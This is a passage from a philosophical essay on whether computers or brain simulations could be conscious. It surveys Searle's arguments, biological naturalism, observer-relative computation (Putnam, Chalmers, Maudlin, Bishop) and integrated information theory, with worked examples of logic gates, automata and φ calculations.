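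The analogies do refute one argument, that a good enough simulation of anything is an example of that thing. But Chandaria and colleagues reply that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. If a programmer simulates a desktop calculator down to its logic gates and somebody types in 2 + 2, the simulated calculator really adds the numbers and answers 4. They say that digital currency is real currency, even though a tikka masala in a computer isn't a real tikka masala. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a similar example of an emulated Atari console on which people can play the game Adventure.

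| Simulated thing | What it takes to be a real one | Is the simulation a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Air and water moving in a certain way | No |
| Digestion | Breaking down food | No |
| Fire | Burning fuel | No |
| Calculator | Giving the right answers to sums | Yes |
| Games console | Running the games | Yes |
| Conscious brain | There being something it is like to be it | Disputed |

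Chandaria and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of levels of description. A simulation keeps the abstract organisation of a thing and leaves out its physical details. It is a real example of the thing if the thing depends only on what the programmer kept. Searle drew much the same distinction when he pointed out that people define carburettors by their physical effects and computers by patterns of symbols. This is why one writer could suggest that a group of trained pigeons could work as a Turing machine, while nobody proposes to build a carburettor out of pigeons.

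The analogy with hurricanes works only if consciousness, like a hurricane, is something that a simulation doesn't reproduce, which is the point in dispute. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the argument assumes this without establishing it. Seth, one of those colleagues, agrees in his own paper that a simulation is sure to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for it, though he doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. Searle might respond that calculators calculate only because their users interpret them that way. This would remove the counterexample, but it relies on his claim that computation depends on an observer, and the analogy was supposed to be obvious without that claim.

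The definition of consciousness can't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Water is part of what people mean by a rainstorm, and correct sums are part of what they mean by a calculator, but "there is something it is like to be it" specifies neither a material nor a computation. The calculator reply therefore doesn't show that a simulated brain would be conscious. It does show that Searle's accusation of dualism is unfair, because calculators are entirely physical and nobody has to believe in immaterial arithmetic to think that a simulated calculator can add.

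Some people defend the sufficiency claim by arguing that a simulated rainstorm wets the simulated people standing in it, even though it doesn't wet the computer. Kanai and Ma observe that simulated water can play the causal role of water within the simulation, for instance by making a virtual body float. Seth objects that simulated people could *feel* wet only if computation were already enough for experience. This seems right, because the virtual body floats in the sense that its coordinates change as they should, which doesn't settle the original question of whether anybody feels anything.

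The analogies still have some force as an argument about the burden of proof. Searle insists that strong AI claims a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not just that it might be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the right program. A simulated calculator really calculates, but simulating most natural things, such as hurricanes, doesn't reproduce them. It is fair to ask defenders of such a strong claim why minds should be like calculators in this respect.

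### What "causal powers" adds

Maynard Smith accepted Searle's correction, but asked what consciousness does depend on if it depends neither on what the units are nor on how they are arranged and behave. He wrote that something must have happened, since no organisms were once conscious and some now are.

Searle had tried to discredit the answer "on how they are arranged" with an example about cocaine, which he described as interfering with the reabsorption of the neurotransmitter norepinephrine at certain synapses. He imagined arranging a huge number of beer cans to match the pattern of the synapses and bombarding them with ping-pong balls to match the activity of the norepinephrine, as accurately as anyone likes. No neurobiologist, he said, seriously believes that the beer cans must be feeling a cocaine high. He is probably right about that, but the example is Block's China brain with cans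 in place of people, and it relies on the same kind of intuition.

Searle's own comparisons offer a better answer to Maynard Smith. The lift on an aeroplane's wing is a physical effect and not just a pattern, because a computer can calculate it to any number of decimal places without producing any. It also doesn't depend on a particular material, since aluminium, wood and feathers can all provide it. If consciousness is like this, viewpoint B remains distinct from both A and C. It differs from A because a simulated pattern of causes and effects is not enough for consciousness, and from C because everything about the process is computable.

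The example also shows that Searle's slogan leaves out a third possibility. Kanai and Ma reserve "duplication" for copying a thing's physical make-up as well as its organisation. An aeroplane neither duplicates a bird in this sense nor simulates one, yet it flies. Searle required an artificial brain to duplicate the brain's *powers*, and showing that a computer isn't a copy of a brain doesn't by itself show that it lacks them.

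The idea of causal powers is coherent but not very informative. Engineers can measure lift and horsepower without first settling whether a machine flies or a car moves, but the brain's relevant powers can be described only as the ones that produce consciousness. Searle admitted that his principle was tautological: whatever causes consciousness must have the power to cause it. An engineer can't use the principle to determine whether a silicon neuron, or even an ordinary computer, would have that power. Searle relied on the Chinese Room argument to show that computers lack it, so anyone who rejects that argument gets no new reason to agree from the idea of causal powers.

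Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, makes this complaint about biological naturalists in general, saying it is not always clear exactly which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property matters. Three recent proposals try to be more specific.

### Seth's living machines

Seth and Searle use the name "biological naturalism" for different claims. Seth means that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, whereas Searle never required life. Seth doesn't require carbon, and he thinks an artefact could be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense. He denies the sufficiency claim but largely accepts the simulability claim, because he says any mechanism can be simulated at least approximately, though sometimes badly.

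Seth argues partly that brains don't divide into software and hardware. Programmers can ignore the physics of a chip because its designers made sure that the physics would never affect the result. Brains evolved without any pressure to keep the two levels separate. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth takes this example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. He also cites a 2023 study suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, in which case the same spike both carries a signal and helps maintain the cell.

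These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could replace neurons with chips one at a time, but weaker reasons to doubt the sufficiency claim. Diffusion follows a well-understood equation, and a program can include nitric oxide and oxygen damage if the simulation is made bigger. For a stronger objection to the sufficiency claim, Seth has to show that consciousness requires the real chemicals rather than numbers representing them.

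His positive argument for this begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses when they turn out wrong. Some of the guesses are about the body's own condition, and their main purpose is to keep things like blood pressure and temperature within the limits of survival. Seth thinks emotions and moods are experiences of this kind of regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad. He then argues that the regulation has no lowest level at which mere hardware takes over, because each cell also works to stay alive and, unlike a computer, continually rebuilds the material it consists of.

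To connect guessing with staying alive, he uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. If *y* is a sensory signal and *p*(*y*) is its probability according to the organism's model of the world, a quantity called variational free energy, *F*, is never smaller than the signal's "surprisal":

$$F \ge -\ln p(y).$$

Surprisal is about 0.7 for a signal with a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one with a probability of one in a hundred. An organism that keeps *F* low will therefore mostly receive signals it expects, which for a human include those of a body at about 37°C. Under some standard assumptions *F* amounts to prediction error, so an organism can lower it by guessing better or by acting. Seth suggests that *F* and the free energy that drives metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing. If so, perceiving and metabolising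 would be one continuous process, and a computer would only be modelling it.

The argument's link to life depends on that suggestion, and Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means. If the two quantities merely obey similar equations, a computer can minimise the first without having any metabolism. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* even argues that people who accept the free energy principle should find conscious AI more likely.

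Other critics accept much of the biology but question what follows from it. Kleiner, in a commentary on Seth's article titled *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Two of them, electrical fields and continuous change, are found throughout nature. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, draws on work with unusual organisms and hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can place convincing limits on what conscious systems are made of. Seth replied to the commentaries in *The Stuff Matters*.

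Kanai and Ma probably give the best reply. They agree that if metabolism is part of what constitutes consciousness, a digital simulation without it will not be conscious. But they ask what metabolism contributes. If it plays a causal role that another medium could play, the difference in material isn't decisive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) adds that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

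Seth can answer that an animal that overheats may die, whereas when a simulated body overheats, a number in memory rises and the computer carries on as before. Simulations do lack this risk, but it is less clear why the risk should determine whether a system feels anything. Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive. But every known conscious system has also evolved and consists largely of carbon compounds, and he doesn't think that carbon is essential. He says that his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

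### Block's realizers

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, according to his publication list. It relies on the distinction between a role and what philosophers call its realizer, the thing that fills the role. For example, state A of his odd-and-even machine is a role, and a gear or a transistor could realize it.

Computational processes in the brain also have realizers, which are biological mechanisms that Block calls subcomputational. He questions the assumption that only the roles matter for consciousness. He calls many theories of consciousness "meat neutral" because they specify the roles and ignore what fills them. He thinks they neglect a compelling alternative, that the biological realizers are necessary. This challenges only the sufficiency claim. A program could simulate the realizers as well as the roles, but the computer's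 own realizers would still be electronic.

Much of the support for the alternative comes from a gap in the evidence. People are the only systems that can describe their experiences in detail, and they have both the roles and the realizers. Researchers can therefore use experiments on human brains to find which processes accompany consciousness without settling whether the role or the realizer is responsible. If consciousness depends on the realizers, a simple animal with neurons like ours might be a better candidate for it than a machine that reproduces every computation in a human brain.

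One objection is that the realizers may themselves be computational. The release of a neurotransmitter looks like plain chemistry to someone studying a network of neurons, but a biologist studying a single synapse might describe it as a computation with its own steps. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, reports that Block anticipates this objection and answers that anyone who keeps moving to lower levels of description will eventually reach something that isn't computational.

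Block is probably right that the brain's computations rest on processes that are not themselves computational, but this helps his case less than it seems to. A pocket calculator's logic gates also rest on such a process, the movement of electrons through silicon, yet addition doesn't depend on silicon. Every computation is carried out by physical processes that can be described without mentioning computation, so finding them in the brain is no evidence that consciousness depends on them. Still, it might, and Block can fairly criticize computational functionalists for often passing over that possibility without argument. Showing that it is more than a possibility would require a particular mechanism, and evidence that consciousness changes when the mechanism changes and the computation stays the same.

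### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that consciousness is computation but reject the idea that the material is irrelevant, a position they call biological computationalism. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* gives its two main claims. The first is that brains, to save energy, process information in a way that depends on their material and can't be separated into scales. The second is that brains compute with continuous values as well as discrete ones because they are largely fluid.

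"Can't be separated into scales" means that what happens at one level of the brain depends on details of the levels below, so no single level has a program of its own. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (Milinkovic and Aru), Milinkovic supports this with the brain's limited energy supply and with evidence that computation happens in dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's signals) and in electrical fields. This claim can be partly tested. Seth describes recent measures of whether a high-level description of a system is enough to predict its behavior at that level, or whether lower-level details improve the prediction. A working computer is designed so that the high-level description is enough, but this may not be true of a brain.

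If the brain's scales are inseparable and its values continuous, it isn't running a program in the ordinary sense, and a theory that puts consciousness in the program would have picked the wrong level. But the simulability claim could still be true. With inseparable scales, a simulation has to include the finest scale that matters, which takes enormous computing power. Continuous values are an obstacle in principle only if consciousness depends on detail that no approximation captures. Milinkovic and Aru disagree more clearly with the sufficiency claim, at least for digital computers. They hold that the brain's computations consist partly in its physical and energetic properties, which a digital machine can model without having.

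This leaves biological computationalism more exposed to the calculator reply than the other two positions. A slide rule multiplies using continuous lengths, and a digital simulation of a slide rule also multiplies, to as many decimal places as the user could read. If consciousness depends on *what* the brain computes, it is hard to see why a close digital approximation would lack it. Milinkovic and Aru can reply that it depends on *how* the brain computes, and that the continuous physical process is essential. That is consistent, but then the physical process explains what computation was supposed to explain, and the position is close to Seth's. Seth discusses a similar difficulty for "mortal" computations, which are inseparable from the hardware that carries them out. If computation is enough for consciousness, a good enough simulation of a mortal computation might be enough too.

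Dependence on material isn't unique to living things. Seth describes early experiments in which Adrian Thompson configured electronic chips using a process modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits made use of the distance between their components and the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. These were ordinary electronics, but nobody could have copied the circuits to another chip as if they were software. Biological computationalism can accept this. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* describes the view as implying that engineers who want a mind may have to build a new kind of physical system, without a neat division between software and hardware. Such a machine might be conscious even if no simulation of it would be.

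## Whether computation depends on an observer

The arguments so far assume that whether a machine is running a program is a fact about the machine. In 1990 Searle denied this, arguing that computers manipulate symbols only relative to somebody who treats their physical states as symbols. He said he should have seen this ten years earlier, when he published the Chinese Room argument and took for granted that computers manipulate symbols.

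### Syntax and physics

The Chinese Room was supposed to show that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Searle now added that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics. With two further steps, this becomes an argument about consciousness:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols by rules.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Somebody has to treat it as one.
3. So what a system computes, if anything, depends on an observer.
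4. Whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on an observer.
5. So running a program is not enough to make a system conscious.

Searle himself argued against the claim that the brain is a digital computer, which he thought was too unclear even to be false. His argument extends naturally to consciousness. If running a program were enough for consciousness, somebody could make a wall conscious by thinking of a new way to describe it.

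Searle compared computers to chairs. Explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it as one. He made an exception for people who calculate deliberately. Someone doing long division consciously follows rules, which explains the answer they write down. But that kind of computation needs a conscious mind, so it can't explain where consciousness comes from.

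The argument challenges only the sufficiency claim. A computer's simulation of a brain can be perfectly accurate even if its states represent the brain only because people interpret them that way.

### One device, two gates

Campero and colleagues show that one electronic device can count as two different logic gates. The device has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and its output is 5 volts only when both inputs are.

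| Inputs and output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V → 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V → 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V → 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V → 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The middle column describes an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The right-hand column describes an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases, so the physics of the device doesn't determine which gate it is.

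But the device's behaviour limits which gates an observer can interpret it as. An observer who labels each of the three wires separately can get eight of the 16 possible two-input gates, but never an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. XOR outputs 1 for two of the four input combinations, while this device outputs the same voltage for three of them.

### Putnam's theorem about rocks

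The limits seem to disappear if the observer can also choose which physical states to label. Take a two-bit counter, which runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a rock slowly warming in the sun.

| Time | State of the rock | Counting up | Counting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | *r*<sub>1</sub> | 00 | 11 |
| 9:01 | *r*<sub>2</sub> | 01 | 10 |
| 9:02 | *r*<sub>3</sub> | 10 | 01 |
| 9:03 | *r*<sub>4</sub> | 11 | 00 |

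The rock's states match a run of a backwards counter just as well as a run of the counter. Putnam, who had done much to establish functionalism, turned this kind of matching into a theorem in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton, and that functionalism therefore can't be the basis of a theory of mind.

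Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. Putnam assumes that an open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks is always reaching it. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes and calls the range of states that the system passes through in each minute *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>7</sub>. To make the system implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B, he defines

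$$A = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad B = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6.$$

The system then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other sequence.

Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs is weaker. He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism. Searle made the broader claim in less detail. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running any program, including the brain's.

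### What the counter would have done

Chalmers replies that a physical system must do more than match one run of a computation to implement it, that is, to really carry it out. A counter in state 01 goes to 10 however it got into 01. The rock went from *r*<sub>2</sub> to *r*<sub>3</sub> because the sun kept shining, and if a cloud had passed, it might have gone into a state with no label. An implementation must also have the right transitions for states and inputs that don't come up. If a counter has a reset button, it must be true that pressing the button would give 00, even if nobody presses it.

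This is a good reply, but Chalmers found that it doesn't go far enough. Suppose a system contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. The system's states at unused dial settings can stand for automaton states that never came up, and the clock makes the transitions reliable. Such a system implements every automaton without inputs. If it also keeps a full record of its inputs, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A system of this kind that always prints 0 would count as implementing a machine that works out whether a number is prime and prints 0 regardless.

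His solution is to require separate parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, and each value must belong to a different region of the physical system. The two-bit counter has a low bit *L* and a high bit *H*, which change like this:

$$L' = 1 - L, \qquad H' = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } L = 0\\ 1 - H & \text{if } L = 1.\end{cases}$$

The counter goes from 01 to 10. If somebody switched only the high bit first, the counter would be in 11 and would go to 00 instead. To pass this test, the rock would need one region that acts as the high bit and another that acts as the low bit, so that changing either had the right effect on the next state, but it has no such regions.

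A contrived system could still satisfy Chalmers's definition in principle. If each part of a three-part system recorded the previous state of all three, every later state would have a unique history that an observer could label. But the system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger. Chalmers thinks that such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, and he admits that his definition needs another condition to exclude it. This flaw in the definition doesn't support the claim that walls run WordStar.

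So the claim that everything implements every program is false on any reasonable account of implementation. A weaker kind of observer-relativity remains, because one system can implement several computations at once. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, argues that this happens even on Chalmers's account, and that it undermines the view that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one system may implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, and says we should then expect two minds. That is strange, but it isn't observer-relative, because the system implements both automata whichever one people choose to talk about.

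Shagrir is sympathetic to part of Searle's view. In *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), he says that scientists decide to describe the brain as a computer rather than discover that it is one. He thinks there is still something to discover, though, since what the brain represents may not depend on any observer.

### Mechanisms with a job to do

Piccinini's mechanistic account also narrows what counts as a computer, to mechanisms that have the function of processing certain states by a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. A part of a counter has the function of storing a digit, so it can malfunction. No part of the rock has that function, so a rock that warms up more slowly than usual hasn't miscounted. The account doesn't require anyone to interpret the states. The two-gate device follows the rule "high output only if both inputs are high" whether people call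 the high voltage 1, 0 or nothing.

It is difficult to say where functions come from. A heart plausibly has the function of pumping blood because of what it does for the animal, without anyone having decided on it. A computer chip seems to get its function from its designers and users. If that is the only source, computation again depends on an observer, and a chip that formed by chance would compute nothing even if it matched a working chip atom for atom. It would be odd if the chance chip lacked experiences for that reason alone. A functionalist about consciousness does better to rely on the causal pattern, as Chalmers does, and treat purpose as a matter of how to define the word "computer".

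Searle expected this answer. He agreed that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. But he said it was "no help" because a physical state still becomes a computational one only when somebody gives it that role. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "computation". Searle himself says we could discover a pattern of events in the brain with the same structure as a text editor running on a computer. If such a pattern exists, a functionalist can say that consciousness depends on it, and still accept Searle's use of "computation" for only those patterns that somebody uses.

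### Bishop's pixies

The cognitive scientist Mark Bishop tried to defend Putnam's conclusion by making a weaker claim. In *Dancing with Pixies*, he considers a robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious while it is switched on. Normally the program could follow many sequences of states, depending on what the robot's sensors detect. But once the robot has been switched off and the sensor data are known, only one sequence is left. Turing had described a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn each second unless a brake stops it. If the brake was off the whole time, the wheel's table of rules reduces to a fixed sequence of positions.

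A rock can match a fixed sequence of computational states. So, Bishop argues, if the robot had experiences purely because it went through such a sequence, the rock and every other open physical system had them too. Little conscious "pixies" would be everywhere. Bishop finds this form of panpsychism absurd and concludes that running a program can't produce experience.

The obvious reply is that the robot, unlike the rock, would have behaved differently if its sensors had detected something else. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop argues that this difference cannot matter. He imagines the robot at a basketball game, looking at bright red uniforms. Engineers who know exactly what its sensors will detect delete, one at a time, the branches of its program that won't run. At the end, the robot can only go through a fixed sequence. If it is no longer conscious, its experience must have faded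 or vanished because the engineers deleted instructions that were never going to run.

Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike the original, isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop answered with a broken camera that always sends the program a red image. The robot is then insensitive to colour, but its program is unchanged, and Bishop sees no reason for its experience of red to change. This case is weaker than the first because the program would still respond differently if it received a different image, just as a blind person's visual cortex might still respond to stimulation. The deleted branches are the real problem for Chalmers, and Tim Maudlin had already built an argument on the same point.

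### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin's paper *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) describes a machine called Olympia. In a simplified version of the thought experiment, someone records everything a computer's parts do while it runs a program thought to be sufficient for some experience. They then build Olympia, a much simpler machine that goes through the same sequence of states by a fixed mechanism, like a music box. Olympia isn't running the program, because if one of its parts had started in a different state, the mechanism would have carried on in the same way.

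We could then give each step a backup copy of the original computer that takes over if anything differs from the recording. On this run nothing differs, so the copies never move. But the whole machine would now respond correctly in every possible case, so it is running the program. If somebody disconnects the copies, it stops running the program, although everything that was moving keeps moving in the same way.

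Maudlin adds the premise that whether a system has an experience during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period. Olympia therefore has the same experience with or without the copies. If running the program is enough for consciousness, Olympia is conscious with the copies attached, and so is also conscious without them, when it works like a music box.

This doesn't strictly contradict the sufficiency claim, which allows that things other than programs might be conscious, but it takes away the best defence against Bishop. According to that defence, the rock wasn't conscious because it wouldn't have done the right thing in other circumstances, and the music box wouldn't either. A computational functionalist must either explain why unrealised possibilities matter to an experience or accept that playing back a recording of the right states can be conscious.

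One answer is to reject Maudlin's premise. Campero and colleagues point out that a silent neuron can carry information, just as a 0 in a list of numbers does. That is true when the neuron is connected to others that respond to its silence, but Olympia's copies don't influence anything on this run. Campero and colleagues also report a point in Maudlin's favour from the philosopher Colin Klein, that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

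Maudlin's premise can't be tested by disabling only the neurons that were going to stay silent and asking the person whether anything had changed. The person's answer is part of the brain's activity, which by hypothesis is the same, so they would say "no" whether or not the premise is true. The premise therefore has to rest on how plausible it seems. It does seem plausible, and most people would be surprised to learn that disabling inactive neurons could remove their headache.

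### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In a June 2026 paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma defend intrinsic computational functionalism, a version of functionalism designed to deal with both the rock and Olympia. On their view, a system must implement a computation, and the computation's states must also be the system's own, meaning that the differences between them are real differences in the system that affect what it does when disturbed. Any structure that matters must also stay the same when the labels change. This solves the problem of the two-gate device, since AND and OR are two labels for one structure.

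They illustrate the idea with a tiny system that has two binary variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. Its output is *x*. At each step,

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } u = 0\\ 1 - x & \text{if } u = 1.\end{cases}$$

If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. If somebody sets *y* to 0 after the first step, the third output changes from 1 to 0. A machine with two memory cells that follow the same rule responds to such changes in the same way. A lookup table that lists the right output for every series of inputs gives the same outputs, but no part of it corresponds to *y*, so there is nothing to set to 0.

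Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of intrinsic organisation, any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. They leave open whether consciousness depends only on such organisation, and whether an ordinary computer running a brain simulation would have that organisation.

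They reply to Maudlin that a possibility counts only if it belongs to a part that is helping to produce the system's present state. The memory cell for *y* is in use at every step, so what would happen if it held a different value counts. On this account, Olympia's copies are not part of its intrinsic organisation because they do nothing, so attaching them does not give Olympia the original computer's organisation.

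This is the most promising of the answers, but it may not hold up, because a working part can have idle parts of its own. When both inputs to a logic gate are 0, the components that would respond to two 1s may be doing nothing, and Maudlin can ask why disconnecting those should matter. If they count because they belong to a working gate, then Olympia's copies arguably count too, because they belong to a working machine. Kanai and Ma would need to say how large a "part" is. They acknowledge a closely related gap, which they call the grain-selection problem. A system can have several intrinsic organisations at different scales, and their theory doesn't determine which matters for consciousness.

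### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind also defends the observer argument. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that no program, however complex, could make a machine conscious. Unlike Seth and Block, he doesn't base his argument on biology, and he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical make-up.

According to Lerchner, a digital circuit settles into stable states through ordinary physics, such as a transistor staying near 5 volts, but somebody has to assign these states to a finite set of symbols. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because people have decided that both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner calls whoever makes this decision the mapmaker. A mapmaker needs concepts, and he thinks concepts come from experience. He concludes that computation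 presupposes a conscious being and so cannot create one, just as a map cannot create the person who drew it.

Much of this depends on the second step, which a functionalist does not need. Engineers choose the voltage ranges, but once they have built the circuit, the next component responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, and would still do so if everybody forgot what the symbols meant. This grouping of voltages is part of how the circuit works. Lerchner grants that the stable states are physical, and Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, requires only the pattern of causes and effects among them.

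Lerchner also argues that meaning has no causal effect in a computer, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. He would answer that in a brain the physical process itself constitutes the experience. That may be true, but a functionalist can say the same about the physical process in a computer, and the functionalist isn't shown to be wrong just because people assign symbols to the computer's voltages.

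### "Some description" of the brain

Searle's view of computation also creates a problem for his claim that a computer can obviously simulate the brain, since he required only that there be *some description* of the brain under which it could. By the same standard, a wall runs WordStar under some description, and he thought this showed how little it means to say that something runs a program.

If a system simulates the brain whenever some description matches its states to the brain's, then Searle's claim that a computer can simulate the brain is also empty. A large enough wall would simulate the brain too, and nobody learns anything about brains from that. The claim needs a stronger relation between the simulation and the brain. A useful simulation has to use a program written in advance and get the brain's later states right for inputs that nobody has tried yet. A wall can't do this if somebody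 labels its states only afterwards.

Searle could adopt the stronger standard, and his remarks about simulating a brain down to the last synapse suggest that he would want to. His "yes" would then need evidence from physics and neuroscience. He would also have to accept that some physical systems have the structure needed to simulate a brain and others don't, however anyone describes them. He could still insist that structure isn't enough for consciousness, but he couldn't support this by claiming that the structure depends on an observer.

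## Integrated information theory and physical causal structure

Searle thought that brains have causal powers that computers lack, but he never worked out what those powers are. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers an exact account of what they might be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Its supporters accept that a computer could simulate a brain but deny that the simulation would be conscious. They base this denial on a calculation of how the machine's physical parts affect one another, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets those parts.

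### Axioms about experience

The theory starts from experience rather than from the brain. The current version, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) published as *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begins with the axiom that experience exists. Five more axioms describe properties that every experience is supposed to have, and each comes with a postulate, a matching requirement for physical systems.

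| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement for a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | Its parts affect one another |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular earlier and later state |
| Integration | It is one whole | It does this as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits | A definite set of parts does it |
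| Composition | It has a structure | Groups of parts have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

*The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism*, a critical paper, calls the axioms "purportedly self-evident". Few people would deny the axiom that an experience belongs to someone, but the axiom that every experience has definite limits is less obvious. Someone who suddenly notices that a clock has been ticking may be unable to tell whether the ticking was part of their experience a minute ago.

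A bigger difficulty is that the axioms could all be true without showing which physical systems are conscious. If every experience is unified, perhaps a conscious system must be physically unified in some way, but it doesn't follow that every physically unified system is conscious. To bridge this gap, supporters add the hypothesis that a system's structure of causes and effects accounts for every property of its experience. That may be true, but introspection can't establish it.

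### Calculating φ for two units

The calculation starts with a table that gives the probability of every possible next state for each present state of a system. An experimenter could in principle fill it in by putting the parts into each state in turn and recording what happens. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, then define a quantity φ<sub>s</sub>, which measures how much the system's influence on itself depends on its being a single whole. To find it, they cut the system into parts, replace whatever passed through the cut with random noise, and see how much difference this makes:

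$$\varphi_e = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the next state that the present state specifies, and *p*<sub>cut</sub> is the probability of that same next state after the cut. A similar formula applies to the previous state, and the theory uses the smaller of the two results.

Kanai and Ma's tiny system from the discussion of observers makes a convenient example. When its input is 0, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*. The calculation holds everything outside the system constant, so the input stays at 0. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the next state is certain to be *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so *p* is 1. There are three ways to cut the system:

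| Influence removed | *p*<sub>cut</sub> | φ<sub>e</sub> | Most that such a cut could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* on *y* | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| *y* on *x* | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |

Calculating backwards in time gives the same numbers. φ<sub>s</sub> is measured at the least damaging cut, because a system is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. Marshall and colleagues measure damage as a share of the most that a cut could destroy, so that cuts through only a few connections don't automatically count as the least damaging. Here each of the three cuts destroys everything it could, so they tie. The rule for ties selects the largest value, so φ<sub>s</sub> is 2.

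Now suppose *x* keeps its own value and *y* still copies *x*. Since *y* doesn't influence *x*, a cut in that direction changes nothing, so *p*<sub>cut</sub> equals *p* and φ<sub>s</sub> is 0. Although *x* still controls *y*, the two no longer form a whole. Any system in which influence between the parts runs in only one direction scores 0 for the same reason.

A set of parts is a complex if its φ<sub>s</sub> is higher than that of any set that overlaps it. According to the theory, only complexes are conscious. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness a complex has. It adds up the causes and effects of every group of parts within the complex, along with the ways they overlap. Its unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

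Much of this procedure seems to go beyond the axioms. Introspection doesn't show that damage should be relative to a maximum, or that ties go to the larger number. The formulas also matter. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, four reliable units specify 4 ibits of information about their next state, but if one unit behaves as expected only 60% of the time, the figure drops to just under 2. Supporters argue that only one measure of information satisfies their postulates, once those are stated precisely. They also rely on two general principles: that among competing candidates the one that exists most is the one that exists, and that nothing exists more than the least it exists. Somebody could accept all the axioms and reject both principles. Marshall and colleagues describe the theory as a work in progress.

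### Four units and the computer that simulates them

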